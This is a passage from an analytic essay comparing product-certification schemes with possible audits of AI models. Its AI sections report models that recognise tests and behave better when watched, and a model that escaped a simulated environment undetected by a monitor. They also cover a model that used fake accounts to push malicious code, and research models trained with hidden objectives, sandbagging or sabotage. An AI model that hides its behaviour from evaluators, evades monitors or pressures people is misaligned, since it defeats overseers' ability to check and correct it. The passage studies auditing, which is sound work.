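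The programme mostly took manufacturers' word for how much energy their products used. It required independent verification for only four of the 20 applications. Officials rejected two of those four after contacting the outside testing body or insisting on a designated laboratory. For the third, the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the fake company instead of independent verification. The fourth was still unanswered when the investigation ended.

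GAO was testing what happens when an applicant lies, so its results don't show how many real products fell short. Manufacturers also tested each other's products, and competitors' complaints had led to action over some LG refrigerators. But the label was valuable enough to attract cheats. Federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products or others the Department of Energy had approved as efficient, and states were about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates. Real companies tried to order products from the fake companies GAO had set up.

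The programme's goal was part of the problem. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found the programme had sought to maximise the number of labelled products at the expense of energy efficiency. An agency that measures its success by the number of labels it awards has a reason to be lenient even if it earns no money from them.

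From January 2011, manufacturers had to have their products tested in an accredited laboratory and certified by a third party before using the label. Inspectors also began taking more products off store shelves to retest them. The agencies agreed to review the standard for home appliances at least every three years, or when about 35% of the products shipped in a category qualified. Some manufacturers complained about the cost of testing and considered participating less.

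According to EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products*, certifiers re-tested more than 1,200 products in 2023 and disqualified 74, for a compliance rate of 94%. EPA publishes a list of the disqualified products. Light bulbs failed disproportionately often, so EPA began supervising their manufacturers more closely. EPA can nominate up to half of the products to be re-tested, and certifiers pick the rest at random (*ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*). If EPA nominates products it suspects, the true compliance rate among all labelled products could be higher than 94%. These figures may also not describe the programme's future, since DOE and EPA have settled how to reorganise it (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*).

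Even when testing is honest, manufacturers may aim only to meet the standard. In *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), Sébastien Houde found that American refrigerator models clustered at the efficiency required for the ENERGY STAR label, with few going much further. This would be expected if buyers saw only a pass-or-fail mark, but large appliances must also carry an EnergyGuide label stating their energy use. Buyers could see which certified refrigerator was more efficient, yet manufacturers still aimed for the threshold. Houde's earlier research found that some buyers relied on the ENERGY STAR label while others compared energy costs or ignored both, which may partly explain this. Rebates for ENERGY STAR products would also have encouraged manufacturers to aim for the threshold.

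However, a certifier that uses a pass-or-fail mark isn't necessarily exploiting anyone. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public may prefer broad grades, because sellers who would refuse an exact score may accept a less revealing one.

### A promise without inspectors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had even weaker checks than ENERGY STAR. The industry's American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. In the early years, the association did not require outside inspections and had no serious penalty for members that ignored the codes.

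*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, after allowing for differences in industry and size. King and Lenox concluded that, without penalties, some companies had used the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

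Companies chose to join the association, so members' slower progress doesn't prove that Responsible Care made any of them worse. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the programme made members better than their competitors. ISO 14001 required outside auditors, and its certified factories spent less time in violation of pollution law, which suggests that outside audits may help. The chemical association later required its members to get independent certification too.

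### Competing labels for wood

Competition from an easier label could push a strict one to lower its standards. The best-known rivalry is in forestry. Environmental groups helped found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and its label required outside inspection from the start. The American timber industry's trade association soon launched its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first relied on companies' own reports.

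Christine Overdevest's *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010) found that competition between two forest certification programmes mainly raised the weaker standard. Environmental groups kept comparing the programmes in public, and the industry programme responded by tightening its rules and adding outside audits. A weaker label is harder to defend when critics can compare its requirements with stricter ones.

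The FSC also relaxed one of its rules. It originally reserved its label for products made entirely from certified wood, but in the late 1990s it began to allow mixtures. Competition may have contributed, but so did a shortage of certified wood, which made the original rule impractical for products such as paper. There is little sign that the rivalry made the stricter label any stricter. The evidence also covers only written requirements, and a tougher rule doesn't guarantee a better-managed forest.

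A campaigner who isn't a forester can still read a forest standard and check whether it limits clear-cutting. But if two certifiers of AI models used different probes and thresholds, outsiders would struggle to tell which certifier was stricter unless both tested the same models.

### Telling an informative mark from an empty one

A certifier that never refuses anyone deserves suspicion, but a low refusal rate can also mean that a strict test has discouraged bad sellers from applying, so TRUSTe's 12% is hard to interpret. GAO's method of submitting products that should fail and counting how many pass is much more informative. ENERGY STAR approved 15 of the 17 fake products it decided on, a false pass rate of 88% for applicants prepared to lie. AI certifiers could be tested the same way, using models with deliberately planted faults.

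Revocations show whether a certifier keeps checking after it has been paid. Two revocations in ten years is implausibly few for a seal with more than 1,000 members, especially when thousands of people had complained. ENERGY STAR disqualified 74 products in a single year, which is reassuring because it suggests the program kept checking products after certifying them.

Re-tests are most informative when the certifier picks the product at random and gets it the way a customer would, because a manufacturer can tune a sample refrigerator for the test but not every refrigerator it sells. The equivalent for an AI model would be to inspect the version customers are using, on a date the developer doesn't know in advance.

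Publishing the failures lets outsiders work out how often certified products fall short and which manufacturers are responsible. It also makes complaints harder for a certifier to ignore, which is why Edelman suggested that regulators publish complaints about certified websites.

A high compliance rate doesn't by itself show that a mark is informative. About 94.6% of the popular websites with TRUSTe's seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests, slightly better than ENERGY STAR's 94%. But 97.5% of the sites without the seal passed, so having it was a bad sign. ENERGY STAR's figure is more impressive because its standard is typically 10% to 25% above the legal minimum for efficiency, and many unlabelled appliances would fail it. To prove that its mark is informative, a certifier has to know how uncertified products would do on the same test. Anyone can buy an unlabelled refrigerator and measure it. But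 unless a developer has published its model's weights, a certifier needs the developer's permission to examine the weights and activations, and a developer that hasn't applied for certification has no reason to give it.

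## What current methods find inside a model

Models may behave better when they detect a test, and recent models often detect signs that they are in one. Their answers in tests may therefore not reliably show how they behave with customers. If the answers were reliable, a certifier could test them and would not need access to the model's weights or activations.

### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported both findings from AISI's December 2026 research.

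A model may detect signs of a possible test without changing its behaviour, but if its behaviour does change, the test can become much less reliable. Suppose an unsound model fails an output test 80% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If it recognises no tests, its false pass rate is 20%. The rate rises to 60% if it recognises half of them, and to about 97% if it recognises 96%. Because sound models also pass, buyers could then learn almost nothing from a pass about whether a model is sound.

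OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Realistic data and tool responses can make this harder, since models can recognize a test by its inconsistencies.

In August 2026 AISI reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake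 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. Good behaviour in more tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because it would fit either explanation.

Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, which takes far fewer resources than analysing its activations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. This method is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also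 better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

Watching only a model's actions is no safer. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched what they did. With the weakest safeguards, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures leave out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful. But in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends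 in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Internal readings in release reports

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that internal analysis found Anthropic's Mythos recognising that it was being tested and adjusting its behaviour, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. The article also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only outputs to work with when it examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found so much test awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

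Anthropic now publishes internal readings of test awareness when it releases a model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from automated safety tests, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

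These percentages are not comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts runs in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test. They are still remarkable figures for a developer to publish about its own product. In more than two-fifths of these transcripts, the model's behaviour may depend partly on its belief that it is being tested.

However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The wording also leaves it unclear how common this awareness is overall. A reader who learns that awareness affected a choice still can't tell whether the model would have done something harmful without it.

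In a technique called steering, researchers add a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, then watch whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being in a test, its good behaviour probably depended on that awareness. According to the summary of a talk by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, simple steering worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on test awareness in Claude Sonnet. Nanda (2025) argued for simpler methods generally in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

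Suppressing one known sign of test awareness may leave others in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can test how well auditors find hidden flaws by planting flaws in a model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this by training a version of Claude to please the automated graders used in AI training at the expense of what people wanted. They invented 52 biases for these graders and taught the model about them. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They also trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

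Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read replies. The first three found the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability. No team had the weights without the training data, so we can't tell from the contest how much each contributed. An auditor who can search the training data may find suspicious passages about graders and chocolate without examining the model's activations.

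Sparse autoencoders provided relevant evidence by revealing features related to the model's objective that became active even while it answered innocent questions. But another successful technique used only the model's outputs. Researchers had the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective because they had trained the model to hide it only in the assistant's replies. This technique requires control over the exact text that goes into the model, which ordinary customers may not have, but it doesn't require interpreting activations.

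Other researchers have since built an open copy of the model for testing auditing tools (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), prompts and replies alone were also not enough for auditors to identify models that researchers had trained to hide some of their abilities.

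### Fifty-six planted faults

Testing tools on one model gives little evidence of how they would perform on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted faults in 56 models trained from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and writing programs that appear to work only because they contain the expected test answers.

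The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on thousands of sample conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9%. The stronger method reduced both figures to about 2% or less.

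The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model in every condition and use one additional tool in most. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many different text fragments, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

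Tools that read or altered activations did worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

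The internal tools helped with the models that were already easiest to catch. For models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. The average success rate for that group was 22.2%.

An extra tool can make an auditor worse. In one of the internal methods, the agent compared the model's normal replies with replies steered towards honesty. The steered replies often described faults the model didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate when chatting with the model.

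Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an auditor achieves with it. They measured what a tool reveals separately, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. An agent could have such information and still miss the fault. With the models that faked working programs, for example, sparse autoencoders found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the programs contained the test answers.

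Agents also neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the simple version of text completion was available, the agent never used it. The better version succeeded largely because it generated varied inputs automatically.

Some of this gap reflects the auditor's limits. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was about a year old by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. A skilled human might also do better with the same clues. But to prove that an inspection works, somebody has to measure how often the whole process, including the person or agent who interprets the readings, reaches the right answer. A developer can't prove it just by showing that the instruments detect something in a laboratory.

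### What a human auditor added

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a whole audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, though without examining the models' internals. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

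Guessing by coin toss would do that once in 32 attempts, so the result is encouraging but small. The sabotaging models had also not been trained to hide their behaviour, and one wrote openly in its reasoning about a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic.

Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them into averages and a summary. The two models without sabotage training also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs' averages look less unusual. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

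All 56 AuditBench models had a planted fault, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor misses faults but not how often it would condemn a sound model. The sabotage experiment also included two sound models. The auditor thought each was more likely than not innocent, but found enough warning signs that investigators would have followed them up in a real audit.

### Reading one property or searching for anything

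Sparse autoencoders were among the weaker tools in AuditBench, and their results elsewhere have also been disappointing. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, the simple classifiers described at the start. The team concluded that probes performed very well and took little compute, and it deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

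*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in data.

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well without finding the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. In a real network the true features are unknown, so an inspector who judged an autoencoder by how well it reproduced activations could easily trust the wrong features.

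Sparse autoencoders can still be useful because they can point to something nobody thought to label, whereas an inspector who builds a probe must know what to look for. In one set of AuditBench models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, it found the bias in eight, because their features included AI governance and regulation, which gave it a topic to ask about. However, two tools that used only outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

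Probes have a better record. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes detected when a model with a planted trigger was switching to its harmful behaviour, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as boring but effective. How well a probe performs depends on the score chosen as the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold detects more deception but also flags more honest answers. Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate and report how much deception the probe detects at that rate.

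A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose honest answers have an average score of 0 and deceptive ones an average of 3, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Honest answers wrongly flagged | Deceptive answers caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% |

Even the middle setting can overwhelm an inspector with false alarms. If a model gives 100,000 answers and 100 are deceptive, the probe raises about 1,000 false alarms and 75 correct ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. An inspector could still learn something by comparing the model's alarm rate with that of a model known to be honest, if such a model exists and otherwise behaves similarly.

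The threshold also has to work outside the laboratory. Researchers usually build deception probes from examples they have written or arranged, and a model that deceives unprompted may produce different activations. If its deceptive answers scored 2 on average instead of 3, the probe in the example would catch only 37% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A model optimised against an internal detector can also come to pass it without becoming any safer.

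### Faults that nobody planted

Planting faults in a model lets researchers check whether a method finds them, but planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant one with a short, narrow round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely, without producing such a readable change.

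Half of the AuditBench models were trained on thousands of documents describing their own hidden behaviour. The best tool, which prompts a model to continue pieces of text, found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on these models, but did much less well on models trained on demonstrations. When a fault is unintended, the training data may contain no documents describing it.

The AuditBench agent was told to look for a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. A certifier examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one. High scores for finding planted flattery and secret loyalties are also weak evidence that a method would find a fault nobody has thought to plant.

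In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. AuditBench trained its models to resist confession, while many accidental faults may be poorly hidden. Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's cybersecurity exercise was not a planted fault, and AISI could see from the model's actions, without decoding its activations, that fake accounts were putting pressure on a real developer.

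Researchers don't know which planted faults best resemble those of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. This should expose tools that work on only one kind of fault. Even so, nobody can be sure that an audit of a real model found everything, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes as the problem of validation. When auditors miss an accidental fault, there is nobody who planted it to tell them, so they may find out only when it causes harm.

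### How reliable inspection needs to be

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can improve. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside models might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. Developers now discover jailbreaks by trial and error. If inspection worked this well, an inspector could rule out whole classes of faults.

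Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current approaches, whether in interpretability or elsewhere, will not produce highly reliable ways to judge or monitor the safety of superintelligent systems. He still wants researchers to invest in interpretability as one of several defences.

Nanda's claim is narrower than its title. It concerns systems far more capable than today's, and he does not argue that output tests are better. He complains that people have held output tests to a strict standard, found that they fell short and assumed that interpretability would meet it. He recommends combining internal methods with others, such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. In a later interview, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive,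 and didn't expect anything else to do so either.

Someone who has found a deceptive model may also need to convince other people. One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from the model's internals would do so, which is a problem for certification. A transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is easy to understand, but a high probe score persuades only people who already trust the probe. Another commenter agrees that current methods are noisy and can be gamed, but thinks they could still help researchers make models safer step by step.

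An imperfect inspection can still help a great deal when added to another imperfect check. Suppose output tests miss 40% of unsound models and internal inspection misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 20% of unsound models get past both. If internal inspection catches only models that the output tests also catch, it adds cost and 40% still get through.

The evidence is mixed on whether internal tools find problems that output-based tools miss. In AuditBench, internal tools helped most on models that output-based tools already caught easily, and on average they made results worse for the models most strongly trained not to confess. This suggests that the two kinds of tools overlap a lot. The best evidence that internal tools can add something comes from test recognition, where internal readings showed that a model had noticed a test even though its written reasoning gave no sign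 of it. Internal inspection is therefore more clearly useful for showing when to doubt good test results than for finding hidden faults on its own.

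## What a certificate of internal inspection could claim

Internal inspection can miss hidden faults, so a certificate based on it would have to be worded carefully. Researchers disagree about how much decisions should depend on such a certificate.

### Evidence for a decision, or the decision itself

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want interpretability to supply the evidence for audits, certification, insurance and purchasing. Developers would design models for inspection, with separable parts and unalterable logs that trace each decision to the circuits that produced it. A certifier could then run the same standard interventions on every new version and check that the circuits behave as before. An insurer could study how a safety-critical circuit might fail, and a buyer could require traceable decisions in the contract.

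Sengupta and colleagues offer a blueprint that hasn't been tested by experiment, and they acknowledge large obstacles. Some of the main tools for testing circuits don't yet work at the scale of the largest models. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, so two competent certifiers could describe different mechanisms in one model. Auditors could also be misled by "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. Building a model for inspection may also make it less capable, in which case the developer would lose performance in addition to paying certification fees.

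*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that internal evidence is useful but calls treating it as the decisive test a fallacy. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues would approve a particular use of a model rather than the model itself, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex task than those working without it.

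Approval would require six things: a defined area of use, outputs that can be checked independently, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. Each scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so excellent evidence about a model's circuits couldn't make up for a lack of monitoring.

A clinical study found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations and how well the model's answers dealt with them. An inspector who detected hazards from the activations might wrongly conclude that the model would warn patients about them.

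The comparison with surgeons is imperfect because a bad surgeon leaves a record of complications, while a model with a hidden fault may not. Konrad and colleagues concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective. Medical products are also not always monitored after approval. Konrad and colleagues report that in one American review, only 62 of 692 approved AI medical devices had documents describing a planned study of performance after release.

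The two proposals are closer than their titles suggest, since both would use internal evidence alongside other checks. Konrad and colleagues are right that a clean internal inspection shouldn't be enough to approve a model, because current methods often miss even planted faults.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports. They do not grade safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are very poor.

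| Level | Main access | Time and rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some private documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
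| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; any staff member or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

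Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to these costs.

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests, and can catch sloppiness or selectively chosen results. At AAL-3 the auditor can examine all of the company's activities and should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who assumes that the company is cheating, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

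Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by about the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Three problems stand in the way:

- An auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and examining the remaining copy would reveal nothing about it.
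- A company can switch off a safeguard in an instant, so the auditor needs monitoring that notices such changes as they happen.
- The information that would convince an auditor is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Researchers have tested ways for both sides to protect their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that nobody was using commercially.

AAL-3 is the first level to include comprehensive interpretability research, although AAL-2 auditors would use some access to internals to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests. A certifier that spent a few weeks examining one model's weights would fall far short of AAL-3, because it would know almost nothing about the rest of the company. The developer may also run research models, cheaper versions and custom versions for particular customers, and could submit whichever model behaves best.

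### What Common Criteria levels told buyers

Computer security has used levels like these for decades. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. The vendor writes a document stating which parts of the product the evaluation covers and what security they provide. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The original system has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which require increasingly detailed documentation and assessment (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019).

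Products that undergo deeper evaluation seem to be somewhat safer. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) matched thousands of certificates with a public database of security flaws. Products certified at higher evaluation levels had less severe flaws on average (correlation −0.28), but not clearly fewer. Vendors choose their level, so the correlation may simply reflect more careful vendors choosing higher levels. The analysis also left out smartcards, whose flaws rarely reach the database.

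A high assurance level can also rest on assumptions that few buyers would accept. Janovsky and colleagues describe a version of Windows that earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. In 2006 the GAO criticised the scheme's American overseer for offering no evidence that certification made products more secure, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006).

Some failures came from what the evaluation left out. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) discusses the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect cryptographic keys. It had the highest rating under FIPS-140, a related American standard, and used tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to guard against anyone opening it. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how the keys could be used. An attacker could have the device create two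 short keys, work out both by trial and error, and join them into one long key. The device accepted the long key as secure and used it to encrypt other keys, which the attacker could then read.

A certified AI model could fail when a customer connects it to uncertified software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm once it can use tools and work through long tasks.

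Other failures came from the inspectors' incentives. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories, and Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business. One card payment terminal was advertised as having passed Common Criteria evaluation, yet a criminal could capture customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate, and the researchers asked for the evaluation report but were refused. The British banks' trade body called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", but some vendors ignored the distinction and few shopkeepers would have noticed it.

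The United States has since dropped the levels. It now tests every product in a category against the same list of requirements (Patel, 2026, *SoK*). Buyers can compare products more easily, but they can no longer choose a deeper evaluation. A common list might suit AI buyers better than levels, since two AAL-2 audits could examine quite different things. The list would be hard to write, though. A laboratory can check one by one whether a firewall supports twelve named encryption methods, but a model's behaviour is learned and has no such list. Patel, a former evaluator, considers it an open question what a requirement for a machine-learning component should state.

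### What a pass is worth when faults are rare

Suppose that 5% of models have a particular hidden fault. An inspection catches 70% of the faulty models, which is better than the best tool's average in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. All of these numbers are invented. Among 2,000 models, the results would be:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 30 | 70 | 100 |
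| Sound | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,835 | 165 | 2,000 |

A model that passes has a 30 in 1,835 chance of being faulty, or about 1.6%, down from 5%. Of the 165 flagged models, 70 are faulty, or about 42%.

So most of the developers who were refused a certificate would have a sound model and a reasonable complaint. The certifier could give every flagged model a second, independent inspection and refuse only those flagged twice. About 91% of refusals would then be correct. But some faulty models would pass the second inspection, which would raise the share of certified models with the fault from 1.6% to 2.6%.

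The effect on price depends on what buyers compare the certified model with. If soundness is worth $100 to a customer, then by the earlier premium formula a model that passed is worth about $41 more than one that failed. But if the mark is voluntary, most unmarked models may never have been inspected. A certified model is worth only about $3.40 more than an uninspected one, because buyers already thought the uninspected model was 95% likely to be sound.

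| Share of models with the fault | Chance of the fault after a pass | Share of flagged models that are faulty | Extra value over an uninspected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% | $0.70 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 42% | $3.40 |
| 20% | 7.3% | 78% | $12.70 |

The incentive to remove the fault is even smaller. Removing it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 95%, so with a premium of $3.40, removal is worth about $2.20 per customer. The same inspection is worth far more when a fault could be very costly. A customer who could lose $10 million should be willing to pay up to about $340,000 to reduce the risk from 5% to 1.6%.

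Nobody knows the real share of models with a given hidden fault, and counting failures among certified models would take too long to show how well the inspection works. Suppose a certifier passes 30 frontier models. If the inspection works as described, there is a 61% chance that none of them has the fault. If certified models are no better than the rest, there is still a 21% chance, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the inspection works. It would take about 60 certified models without a fault to rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that the inspection is useless, and about 180 to show that the fault rate is no higher than 1.6%.

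Even these figures assume that every fault is eventually discovered and that each model is an independent case. Models from the same developer often share data and training methods, so 30 models may count as far fewer. Insurers who crash-test cars can check their ratings against thousands of deaths, but a certifier of frontier models would have to rely mostly on models with faults planted in them. If it caught 70 out of 100 such models, it could estimate its detection rate at roughly 61% to 79%, but only for faults like those it had planted.

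### Three possible claims

A certifier could make three quite different statements about a model.

A certificate could state that inspectors searched for a specific fault and did not find it. For example, inspectors might report that they looked for secret loyalty to a government and found none, and that the same methods had caught 70 of 100 models with such loyalties planted in them. A buyer could use that detection rate to judge how much to trust a pass.

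The claim covers only the fault that was inspected for. If a model has a 5% chance of each of five unrelated faults, the chance that it has at least one is about 23%, and passing an inspection for one of them lowers this only to 20%. A customer who took the certificate as a sign of general safety would be badly misled, as visitors to websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal probably were.

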